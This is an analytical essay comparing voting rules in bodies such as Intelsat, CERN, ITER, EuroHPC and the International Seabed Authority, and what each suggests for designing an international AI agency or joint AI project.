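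The procedure took at most eight days from the staff's finding to the final decision. A government that wanted to prevent the cuts had to find eleven allies, including enough large consumers to reach 60% of the combined weights. The Board could reverse a decision to hold back the measures at any time by an ordinary majority. If the staff failed to report a shortage, any member could ask them to make a finding and then take the matter to the Board, which could activate the measures by an ordinary majority.

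This is probably the IEA's most useful lesson for AI. A large voting share for the United States or China, the usual focus of debate over weighted voting, is much less of an obstacle if the agreed response starts automatically. The founders of an AI agency could specify what happens when, say, a training run exceeds a limit without approval, and require a special majority to stop that response. Scher and colleagues' draft is weaker, because an emergency change to its limits lapses unless the council approves it. Under the IEA's approach, the change would last until the members voted it down.

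Someone has to determine that the trigger has occurred, and this would be harder for an AI agency than for the International Energy Agency. A 7% fall in oil supply can be measured from shipments and stocks, but an AI agency would need evidence of what a company had done inside its own data centre. The state that had to supply this evidence might also be the one facing the penalty.

IEA members have also acted by voluntary agreement, even though the agency has binding emergency rules. On 11 March 2026 they agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, which the Baltic States' Energy Ministers (2026) described as a voluntary collective action.

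### Customs records and opposed sides

Coffee is easy to count because it crosses a border, where the exporting and importing countries can both record it, and exporting members also issue certificates of origin. The International Coffee Organization (2025) told governments that it circulates its figures before each year's recalculation, and that a member can ask for a correction if it names an official source. Much as different AI chips are converted to H100-equivalents, members convert all forms of coffee to green beans, counting dried cherries at 50% of their weight and beans still in their parchment skin at 80%. These ratios cause little trouble because they describe how much of the product is bean. The ratio between two AI chips, however, depends on the task, so a government could argue for whichever task favours its own chips.

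Chips are also traded internationally, but trade records are a weaker guide to who controls them. People soon drink the coffee that a country imports, so each year's trade is a fair measure of its current interest. A chip stays in use for years, and a company in one country can rent it from another without anything passing through customs. An agency that relied on trade records would credit the country that hosts a data centre, even if foreign companies used all of it.

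The larger problem is finding two opposing sides. Coffee exporters generally want high prices and importers want low ones, and each needs the other, so equal chambers make sense. An AI agency could likewise separate net exporters of AI chips from net importers. As the main producer, Taiwan would probably have a veto in the exporters' chamber, if the other members let it join. The United States might well be a net importer, because its companies have many of their chips made in Taiwan, and it would then have a veto in the importers' chamber. But the two have similar interests on the most important question, whether to limit training, because a limit would reduce Taiwan's sales and restrict how American companies could use the chips they had bought.

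A more natural division would be between states that have frontier AI and states that are only exposed to its risks. But the two groups are far from equal in strength. Coffee importers need exporters, whereas states with frontier AI could keep developing it without the consent of most other states. Giving each group an equal chamber would be a political concession, as when the International Seabed Authority gave developing countries their own chamber. The IEA avoided this problem by leaving out oil exporters, but an AI agency can't leave out the states that build AI.

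There seems to be no published count of how often the coffee, timber or energy bodies have held formal votes. The rules and available examples suggest that they tend to decide by agreement. The coffee Council has to try for consensus before voting, and the IEA says its ministers invited Colombia unanimously. Zamora found in 1980 that organisations with weighted votes also operated with the most consensus. Forethought repeats this finding but doubts whether it still holds. Zamora attributed the consensus partly to objective criteria and capable staff, and partly to narrow functions that didn't threaten any individual member. An AI agency could hire capable staff and might agree on criteria, but its main function would be to restrain the members with the most votes.

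## Votes by investment share: Intelsat and Inmarsat

Intelsat's members owned its satellites together, whereas coffee exporters each sell their own coffee. A single percentage determined how much each member paid, how much of the system it owned and how many votes it had. From 1964 these percentages were based on forecasts of telephone traffic and gave the United States a majority. From 1973 they were based on actual use of the satellites, and the United States could cast no more than 40% of the votes.

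### The opening shares

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the 1964 text, which calls each percentage a quota. An annex lists quotas for nineteen countries without giving a formula.

| Country | Quota, equal to its votes | Payment towards the first $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122.0 million |
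| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Twelve other European states together | 9.9 | $19.8 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million |

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) gives the initial American share of Intelsat as 60.1%, which looks like a typo for 61.0%. The nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100% if the American share is 61.0%, and Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law* also gives 61%.

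The difference matters because new members' quotas came proportionally out of the existing ones and were capped at 17% in total, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its original quota. For the United States, 83% of 61% is 50.6%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that MacAskill and Hadshar report. But 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, which is not a majority.

The guarantee held only if the United States kept paying. If the system cost more than the estimated $200 million, any member could decline to pay its part of the excess, but its quota would then shrink and the quotas of those who paid would grow.

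Using telephone traffic as the measure favoured the United States, which made more international calls than any other country. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the forecasts also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so the United States gained votes from calls between its mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. West Germany gained no votes this way because all its domestic calls were too short to count.

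The Soviet Union, which took no part in the negotiations, objected to the measure used to set votes. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* describes talks in June 1964 at which Soviet officials questioned an American majority that depended on telephone calls and gave little weight to television. The Americans replied that a country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. This answer had little to do with telephone calls, which suggests that the founders had a rough idea of the vote shares they could accept before they settled on a measure, as Forethought did for its joint AI project.

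### Decisions that needed an ally

The members' representatives sat on a committee that tried to act unanimously and, according to MacAskill and Hadshar, usually did. If it couldn't agree unanimously, an ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. But the United States couldn't form a quorum alone, because a quorum required at least 8.5 votes in addition to the largest member's.

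Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 votes at the opening quotas. These decisions included the type of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges and new members' quotas. The United States could veto all of them because the other members together had only 39 votes.

The United States also needed European support to pass them. Even with the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, it was 4 votes short, and European countries held all the remaining votes. Britain, France and West Germany could each make up the difference alone, and Italy and Switzerland could do so together.

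If the committee had still not decided after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for certain decisions on the type of system, budgets, contracts and launches. Britain had 8.4 votes, just too few for it and the United States to pass a measure by themselves. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could pass a measure with their support and without Europe. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the European bloc.

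The lower requirement applied only to the first satellites and the initial global network. The Europeans could therefore only delay the work that the United States most wanted to finish. On other subjects, such as charges to users, they could block decisions for as long as they stayed united.

This protection was weaker than it looked, because the requirements of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed the same while new members diluted everyone's quota. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could reach 12.5 together with Canada, Australia and Japan. If newcomers reached their limit of 17%, the United States would need only their support. American officials had expected developing countries to accept American terms easily, so Europe could have lost its power to block important decisions as Intelsat grew.

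A rule of this kind can also give a veto to a country the drafters didn't have in mind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that all countries other than the United States and China together have only 10% of AI compute. If votes were proportional to compute and important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share, none could pass without China. If they needed only 8.5, the other countries could supply the extra votes.

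Governments could sign for themselves or appoint a telecommunications operator to invest and vote. The United States appointed the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company created by Congress in 1962. The President chose three of its fifteen directors, and telephone companies and public shareholders elected six each. Comsat managed the satellite system for a fee, so the largest voter was also the main contractor. Its fee was one of the fourteen subjects that needed the extra votes, which gave the other members some protection. A joint AI project would need the same protection if an American AI company both built the project's models and cast the American votes.

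### Early control for later renegotiation

The Europeans accepted an American majority partly because it was supposed to be temporary. A position paper for a February 1964 meeting, published in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, says that American bargaining power may be greatest in the system's first years, while only the United States has the rockets and the technology. It predicts that the Europeans will demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting Comsat run the interim one.

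Comsat gave the more neutral reason that satellite technology was changing too fast for anyone to foresee what a permanent agreement would need (COMSAT News, 1969). Both explanations are plausible, and either could justify an interim agreement on AI.

The 1964 agreement set a schedule for its own renegotiation. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. Members were to try to bring the new agreement into force by January 1970. It had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let all parties contribute to general policy.

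The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, both on time. The new agreement took effect only in February 1973, three years late. Until then the interim rules from 1964 stayed in force because they had no expiry date. The United States could have kept its majority longer by refusing to settle, which makes its eventual agreement more impressive. To avoid giving a dominant member that option, the weaker members of an AI project should probably ask for an interim voting rule that expires.

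The promise of renegotiation may have encouraged delay even before 1969. A paper in the file *White House Working Group on Comsat Service to Less Developed Nations* reports that foreign members seemed to expect more influence over the new agreement if the satellite system had made little progress by then. Some of them also owned larger shares of undersea cables than of Intelsat, and earned more when calls went by cable. The paper gives an American view of other countries' motives, but the incentive was real. Partners in a joint AI project might also hold back money or chips as a renegotiation approached, particularly if they had shares in a rival developer.

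### Votes by measured use

Traffic forecasts turned out to be a poor basis for permanent shares. The White House paper found that use of Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, was falling seriously behind projections. By the 1969 conference, the forecasts used to set the quotas no longer matched how members used the system, according to the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

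The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) based investment shares on measured use instead of the forecasts. Each member's share equalled its percentage of all the members' use of the satellites, subject to a small minimum. A member whose use grew from 2% to 4% of the total had to put in more capital and owned more of the system.

A country's votes didn't always grow with its investment, because only some kinds of use counted towards them. International telephone and television services counted, as did domestic services that crossed the high seas or another country's territory, so calls between California and Hawaii earned votes for the United States. Most other domestic services did not count, even though a country that used them had to invest more. An AI agency could similarly count only the chips that companies use to train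 large models, if it could tell them apart from other chips.

The members voted on a Board of Governors, with votes weighted by use. About twenty governors represented the largest investors, or groups of smaller investors with enough combined investment to earn a seat. Up to five more represented regional groups of at least five small investors, regardless of how much they had invested. Seats and votes changed only once a year. The 1969 conference statements had warned that the Board would work badly if its membership shifted with every change in use.

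No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally rather than in proportion to use. Suppose the United States accounted for 52% of the relevant use on a Board of 25. The other 24 governors would split the extra 12 percentage points and get half a point each. A governor with 1% would rise to 1.5%, and one with 10% to 10.5%. Small investors therefore gained the most relative to their original share.

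A substantive decision could pass in two ways:

| Route | Governors in favour | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| By weight | At least four | At least two thirds of the total |
| By number | All but three, or more | Any amount |

If the United States had 40% of the votes, the first route alone would have given it a veto, because the other governors would have had only 60%. The second route removed that veto, since any 22 governors on a Board of 25 could pass a measure without the United States. Blocking both routes took at least four governors with more than a third of the votes between them. The United States therefore needed three allies, though they could be the three smallest investors on the Board.

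The coffee agreement has no such route, so its cap leaves the European Union with a veto. An AI agency could copy the second route without further lowering the leading state's vote share. But the United States would probably refuse to join an agency in which nearly all the other members could impose a training limit on it, even though it could accept losing a vote on the price of a telephone circuit.

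### Equal votes beside weighted ones

Intelsat also had two bodies in which votes were equal:

| Body | Who voted | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | States, with one vote each | Treaty amendments, relations with other states, advice on general policy |
| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or their operators, with one vote each | General rules on charges and on access to the satellites |
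| Board of Governors | Governors, with votes by use | Satellites, contracts, budgets and the actual charges |

Both equal-vote bodies decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Neither could take over the Board's work, because the agreement barred each body from interfering with the powers of another. For example, the Assembly could recommend a long-term policy, but the Board chose the satellites.

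This was close to what the United States had wanted. According to the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, its October 1967 proposals called for a low-key assembly and for Comsat to remain manager, at least for the time being. But the Assembly got a decisive role in amending the treaty and had to confirm the Board's choice of Director General, and Comsat lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979.

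A joint AI project could divide its decisions in the same way, with weighted votes on spending and equal votes on amendments. The decision to release a model is harder to classify. Intelsat's division would treat it as an operational matter for the largest investors. But a release would expose other states to risks whether or not they had invested, which is a reason to give the decision to the assembly or to require the consent of both bodies.

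### Inmarsat's version

Inmarsat provided satellite communications to ships under a convention signed in 1976. As in Intelsat, members invested in proportion to their use, and their investment shares determined their votes on the Council, the main decision-making body. Eighteen of the Council's 22 seats went to the largest investors or groups of investors. An Assembly, in which each state had one vote, filled the other four, taking into account geography and the interests of developing countries. A substantive decision needed the support of a majority of the Council's representatives, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the votes.

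Inmarsat limited each member to 25% of the votes, but its cap was softer than Intelsat's. A member above the limit could offer its excess investment to the others. If they took it, they gained the votes and had to pay for the investment. If they didn't, the large member could cast the extra votes itself. Intelsat cut a large member's votes without reducing what it had to invest. Inmarsat's rule is fairer to the member that pays, but it protects small members only if they can afford to buy the excess. Many couldn't if the investment were in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

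Inmarsat also had to decide which country was using the system when a ship called the shore. Its operating agreement credited half of the use to the ship's country and half to the country on land. An AI agency could similarly divide the credit for a data centre's chips between the country that hosts them and the home country of the company that uses them, so that neither country gets all the votes for chips that the other partly controls.

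### How well the precedent fits AI

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power and its allies can agree quickly on weighted votes. The interim agreement came only two years after the American law that created Comsat. The first satellite followed in 1965 and global coverage in 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the speed partly to the small number of negotiators and the decision to postpone the hardest questions. The United States also avoided the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to insist on equal votes.

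But the talks were quick partly because the Europeans had little choice. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States depends much more on allies for AI, because of the chip supply chain, and that those allies could hold out for better terms. The allies would also have more to gain from joining than Europe did in 1964, so it's hard to say whether talks on AI would take longer.

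The exchange of early control for later renegotiation depended on what each side expected. Everyone thought the American technological lead would shrink, so the Europeans could expect a stronger position at the second conference. The United States cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and less about running the system afterwards. If AI eventually speeds up its own development, the leading country might be further ahead by the time of the renegotiation. Its partners would then have little reason to trust a promise of future influence, and the most important decisions might already have been made.

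Intelsat could easily measure each country's use of its service because it sold that service. A joint AI project that sold access to its models could likewise measure each country's use from its bills. An AI agency that sold nothing would have no bills and would have to gather information about chips owned by others. Forethought's scheme fixes the American share in advance, so it is closer to Intelsat's 1964 quotas than to the rules that replaced them.

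The larger difference is that Intelsat had very little power to restrain its members. The founders wanted a single global system, and the interim agreement ruled out regional satellites. The 1971 agreement required a member that planned separate satellites to go through a procedure that ended in a recommendation from the Assembly. American control of rockets was probably a stronger constraint than any vote. In 1965 the United States prohibited launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no launcher of its own for them until 1979. By the 1980s, regional systems were competing with Intelsat.

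As competition grew and the Cold War ended, rich countries lost interest in supporting Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001. Telephone users could use other satellites or fibre-optic cables. But if the leading states lost interest in an AI agency, no company would have a commercial reason to take over its inspections.

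## Votes by contribution: CERN, ESA, ITER and EuroHPC

Unlike Intelsat, research bodies sell little, so their members pay for the machines directly. Some of these bodies don't weight votes by payment, and others weight them only for certain decisions.

### A financial majority at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote in its Council. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay according to their average national income over three years. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the states voting, so a group of small payers can outvote the largest. Forethought notes that the choice of equal votes was controversial and that outside observers wanted weighted ones. Equal votes were probably easier to accept because the Convention rules out military work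 and requires CERN to make its results available. A state that loses a vote may have to pay for an experiment it didn't want, but it can still use the findings.

Contributions do count in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council on money. Each state has one vote there too, but many decisions need a double majority, in which the states in favour must also provide a minimum share of the contributions. The committee's rules in CERN (2022) include these thresholds:

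| Decision | States in favour | Their share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Awarding a contract | Over half of those voting | No minimum |
| Financial statements | Over half of those voting | 51% of all contributions |
| Scale of contributions | Two thirds of all members | 51% of all contributions |
| Annual budget | Two thirds of those voting | 70% of the contributions of states present, and 51% of all contributions |

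The double majority lets large payers block a budget but not pass one on their own. Suppose 24 states attend and vote, and the two largest payers provide 35% of the money. Those two can block the budget because the others provide only 65%, less than the required 70%. Any nine states can also block it, even if they pay almost nothing. Abstentions count as votes against in the 70% test, so a large payer can block a budget without openly opposing it.

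An early CERN draft resolution applied a financial majority to the budget, the medium-term plan and an index of costs. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* later extended the principle to most other Finance Committee decisions. Its stated reasons were that financial decisions needed satisfactory support from the members and that CERN expected more states to join. CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* lists it under the June 2002 Council session. The extension was supposed to end when CERN finished building the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, but the 51% test was still in the 2022 rules.

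The Council can ignore the Finance Committee's recommendations, but according to the later draft it had never contradicted them. CERN therefore gave its largest payers a check on spending by resolution, without amending the Convention, which would have needed every member's consent. States that join an AI agency because it promises equal votes should ask whether a majority could later add a financial test in the same way.

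### Programmes that members can refuse

CERN divides its work into programmes, and each member chooses which to join, though it must join at least one of the basic ones. It pays only for those it joins and generally has no vote on the others. The treaty text in FCDO (1960), from the British foreign ministry, already denied states a vote on most matters in a supplementary programme unless they had agreed to contribute to it.

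A state that joins a programme takes on some risk. The Council can set a minimum period of participation, together with a limit on spending during that period, and any participant can then veto a change to either. After the minimum period, a state can leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A state that joins late must still make a special contribution towards the capital already spent, and CERN uses that money to reduce the other participants' bills.

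Each state has one vote in the Council of the European Space Agency (ESA), but contributions count in decisions on its optional programmes, where members choose how much to pay.

Optional programmes limit how much a majority can harm a state it outvotes. If most members want a new accelerator, they can't make a reluctant member pay for it. A joint AI project could similarly let members opt out of funding individual training runs. But a government that objected to a run because it thought the model would be dangerous would face the same danger whether or not it paid.

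### Weighted votes and unanimity at ITER

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Forethought reports that their votes are weighted by their contributions, which gives the EU 45.6% of the vote and each of the others 9.1%.

If a decision needed a simple majority, the EU could pass it with any one partner, and the other six members could outvote the EU only if they all agreed. The EU's Banzhaf index would be 84%, and each other member's just under 3%. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, changes to cost sharing, the choice of Director-General, new members and amendments. On these decisions, every member has a veto and an index of one seventh. The members also needed unanimity to adopt the system of weighted votes.

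ITER is good evidence that the United States, China and Russia will join a body with weighted votes, and that the United States will accept a much smaller share than another member, but it gives little reason to think any of them would accept being outvoted on something important. In a joint AI project with the same rules, the largest contributor would have extra influence over routine decisions, but any member could refuse to fund the next year's work.

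### EuroHPC and its AI gigafactories

The closest existing case to a joint AI project is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers, some of them for AI. Its voting members are the EU, represented by the European Commission, and the participating states. The 2021 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, names 29 such states and lets four more take part if they join certain EU programmes. The EU always has half of the votes on the Governing Board. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision:

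| Decision | How the states' half works | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, staff and new members | Equal votes | The EU, plus at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans to buy supercomputers, and where to put them | Only EU member states vote | The EU, plus 55% of those states with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its later transfer, sale or closure | Votes by contribution to that computer | 75% of all votes |

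Contributions therefore count only after the members have agreed to buy a computer and chosen its host. None of the decisions in the table can pass without the EU's vote.

If the EU votes in favour, a decision on a particular computer needs another 25% of all votes, which is half of the states' total. Suppose three states provide 60%, 25% and 15% of the states' contributions. They then hold 30%, 12.5% and 7.5% of all votes, so the EU and the largest contributor can pass any decision on the computer together. The other two states pay 40% of the states' contributions, but their votes can never change the outcome. If the three states instead paid 45%, 30% and 25%, any two of them could pass a decision with the EU.

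A state that contributes nothing to a EuroHPC computer has no vote on it, but its researchers can still use it. The EU gets computing time in proportion to its payment, up to 50% on the most powerful machines, and gives public-sector users across the member states free access to that time. This access makes the loss of a vote much easier to accept. Members can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice. Countries that left after helping pay for computers under an earlier regulation still have votes on those computers.

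In January 2026 the EU extended these rules to "AI gigafactories", large sites for developing and running very large AI models. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the next generation of frontier models is expected to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as EuroHPC's most powerful existing AI facilities.

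The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match the EU's payment. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the rest and covers the running costs. If the EU and the states each pay 17%, the consortium pays 66%. The consortium runs the site but has no vote on the Governing Board.

Each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval for major changes of ownership or purpose and for giving access to foreign users who might threaten EU interests. When the Governing Board makes decisions about this body, the states' votes depend on their financial commitments to the gigafactory, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. But the Board uses the population rule to choose the consortium.

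The EU's half of the votes doesn't depend on what it pays. If the states paid twice as much as the EU towards a gigafactory, the EU would provide a third of the public money and still have half of the votes. Forethought's proposal fixes the leading member's share in the same way.

Every national delegation voted for the 2026 amendment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). That shows small states as well as large ones can accept weighted votes on AI infrastructure. But these governments already share a budget, a court and long experience of majority voting, and they were deciding how to run facilities they could choose not to fund.

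### Paying in chips, electricity or space

Some members would rather contribute goods than money. ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished components, and the project credits each component at a value agreed in advance, whatever it costs to make. A member that spends more than the agreed value bears the extra cost and gets no extra credit, while one that spends less keeps the difference.

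EuroHPC is the existing body most like a joint AI project. Its 2021 rules count a host state's cost of operating a supercomputer as a contribution in kind, which earns votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified it beforehand. For gigafactories, only financial commitments earn votes. The Council of the European Union lets states donate computing time on their AI facilities to EuroHPC, but this time doesn't count as a contribution in kind and so earns no votes.

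One reason to be cautious about giving votes for chips is that the price used to value them can greatly change a state's vote share. Suppose a chip-producing state gives a joint AI project 10,000 H100s while the other members pay $1 billion in cash. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 each, the chips are worth roughly $310 million, and the state gets 24% of the votes. If the chips cost only $10,000 each to make and the project credits them at cost, the state gets 9%. The producer would argue for the market price, since it could have sold the chips. The other members could reply that a state with a near-monopoly partly sets that price.

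Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If credit is fixed at the start, as at ITER, a state that donated chips keeps its votes after they become obsolete, and so does a state that gave cash the project spent on similar chips. Revaluing only the donated chips would penalise the state that supplied them early, when the project may have needed them most.

Crediting electricity at its actual cost gives more votes to less efficient suppliers. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which cost about $35 million at $40 per megawatt-hour and $105 million at $120. One state could therefore get three times as much credit as another for powering an identical data centre. A common price per megawatt-hour would solve this, but the members would have to agree on it.

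Data-centre space is harder to value because the host keeps the building and could cut the power or seize the chips in a dispute. The host would have this leverage in addition to any votes, so the other members could reasonably credit the space at less than its commercial rent.

EuroHPC counts committed contributions, so a state can vote before it has paid in full, but EuroHPC suspends the votes of members that default on their financial commitments. A project that accepted a promise of ten years' electricity would need either a similar penalty for a state that stopped supplying it or a rule that credited the electricity only as it arrived.

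### States that would rather not pay

Votes by contribution seem to work best when states choose to join a programme, can leave it, and get roughly what they pay for. This fits the political economist Elinor Ostrom's theory of shared resources, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI, with EuroHPC among its examples of pooled compute. Two of Ostrom's principles are that members' burdens should bear some relation to their benefits, and that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. A supercomputer paid for by willing states can satisfy both.

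This would be much harder for an AI agency that limits training. The limits could cost a state with advanced AI companies far more than its fee, while other states might lose little beyond the fee they pay. Votes based on fees would therefore not reflect how much each state loses under the rules or how much it gains from the lower risk, which would benefit even states outside the agency.

A country that leaves CERN gives up its part in the accelerators, but one that left an AI agency could go back to training the models the agency had forbidden. The agency could not make its limits optional either, because the states most likely to opt out would be the ones whose training it most needed to limit.

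An agency could still weight votes by contribution for some decisions. Members might set up an optional programme providing compute for safety research, with votes and computing time in proportion to what each state paid. States that didn't join would have no vote on the programme but would keep their vote on training limits. A double majority like CERN's could protect the main payers from unlimited bills, though it would also let a large payer block the inspectors' budget. To prevent that, the founders could let the previous year's budget continue until members agreed on a new one.

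## Votes by interest group: the International Seabed Authority Council

At ITER and EuroHPC, a state can gain votes by paying more. In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, every member has one vote, and a state's stake in seabed minerals affects only which group it sits in. In most of these groups, a majority of the members can block a decision.

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Authority controls mining of the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but commercial mining has not begun anywhere (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). The Council's current rules come from a 1994 agreement that rewrote Part XI, the Convention's chapter on mining (text in Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*,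 2019).

### The 36 seats

The relevant minerals are cobalt, copper, manganese and nickel. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists the members:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumers | 4 | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports, by value | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B: investors | 4 | States among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
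| C: exporters | 4 | Major net exporters that produce the minerals on their own territory, including at least two developing states | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D: special interests | 6 | Developing states that are, for example, populous, landlocked, islands or very poor | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| E: regional balance | 18 | States from every region | Fourteen developing states, Norway, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom |

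Groups A, B and C each form a chamber, and the developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth, which had 20 members in 2026. The other four members of D and E (Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom) belonged to no chamber. Forethought counts all 24 members of D and E as developing states, which overstates the fourth chamber's size.

The agreement reserves one consumer seat for the largest economy in Eastern Europe and another for the state that had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994, which was the United States. Because the date is fixed, the second seat would not pass to China if China's economy became the largest.

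### How three states can defeat thirty-three

The Council must first seek consensus, and it can postpone a decision to allow more negotiation. If consensus fails, a proposal of substance passes only if two thirds of the members present and voting support it and no chamber opposes it by majority. A few decisions, including how to share the benefits of mining, always need consensus.

Suppose that in 2026 the Council voted on a stricter environmental rule. China, Japan and Russia voted against it, and Italy and the other 32 members voted for it. The proposal would fail despite having 92% of the votes, because three of the four consumers opposed it. If Russia changed sides, the consumers would be split two to two, which is not a majority against, so the proposal would pass by 34 votes to 2.

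| States that want to block a proposal | Votes they need if all 36 members vote |
|---|---|
| Consumers, investors or exporters | 3 of the 4 in any one chamber |
| Developing states | 11 of the 20 in their chamber |
| Any mixture of states | 13 of 36 |

The Banzhaf index is 3.3% for each member of the small chambers and 2.5% for every other Council member. This understates the small chambers' advantage because the index ignores shared interests. Three large consumers are much more likely to oppose the same proposal than three states chosen at random.

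The Authority's Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can't override a chamber. On any matter that the Council also deals with, the Assembly must either base its decision on the Council's recommendation or send the matter back to the Council.

The agreement reverses the rule for mining plans. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council approves it unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two investors could therefore save a recommended plan even if the other 34 members voted to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. As in the International Energy Agency's emergency system, the voting rule favours the default outcome.

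### Whether the United States stayed out over weighted votes

Forethought says that the Authority failed to bring in the United States without weighted voting. This claim doesn't fit the record well.

The United States refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of Part XI. It wanted more influence over decisions and objected to compulsory transfers of mining technology and limits on production. Informal talks began in 1990 and led to the 1994 agreement. In *Testimony of William H. Taft IV* (2003), the State Department's legal adviser told senators that the agreement overcame every American objection to Part XI. Taft said the United States would have "an effective veto (in combination with two other consumer States)" in the Council. It would also have an absolute veto in the Finance Committee, which must make a recommendation before the Council or Assembly takes any decision with financial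 consequences. Taft mentions no American demand for weighted votes.

Taft was asking the Senate to approve the treaty, so he had reason to make the terms sound good. But the previous administration, from the other party, had also accepted them. The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The agreement let states that had not yet ratified it take part in the Authority as provisional members, with the same rights as other members, until November 1998 at the latest. The United States was a provisional member until 1998, according to the International Seabed Authority's (2026) guide to who qualifies for each group.

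American membership therefore ended because the Senate had not approved the treaty, and it still hasn't. *Senate Executive Report 108-10* also says that the 1994 changes met American objections. Taft expected opponents to complain about the cost, another international bureaucracy and payments on offshore oil and gas, and to argue that the United States could rely on customary law instead. He did not expect them to say that American votes should count for more. Individual senators may have had other reasons, but there is little evidence that weighted voting would have changed the result.

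Weighting votes by consumption would also serve the United States badly today. The International Seabed Authority estimates that China accounted for 50.6% of world consumption of the four metals in 2020–2024 and the United States for 4.3%. With votes in those proportions, China could pass ordinary decisions alone. The United States is better off with a guaranteed seat in a chamber of four, and that seat is still available. When the International Seabed Authority (2026) re-elected Italy in July 2026, it recorded that Italy would give up its place if the United States joined.

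The American government has instead revived its own licensing system. A 1980 law lets it license companies to mine in international waters, which Congress intended as a stopgap while states negotiated the Convention. President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining in April 2025. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven companies had since submitted about a dozen applications for areas in the Pacific. In the main nodule field, the areas that companies have requested or received under American law are about half as large as those the Authority has allocated there, and some overlap the Authority's areas.

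Conservation groups have sued over the Trump administration's first certification of an exploration application, a step that comes before a licence (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November 2026 the applicant, The Metals Company, said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

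The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas. Under the Convention, nobody may acquire rights to seabed minerals except through its own system, as the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026) reports that at the July 2026 meetings the Authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive right to regulate. The dispute is about whether the Authority has any power over American companies, and only indirectly about its voting rule.

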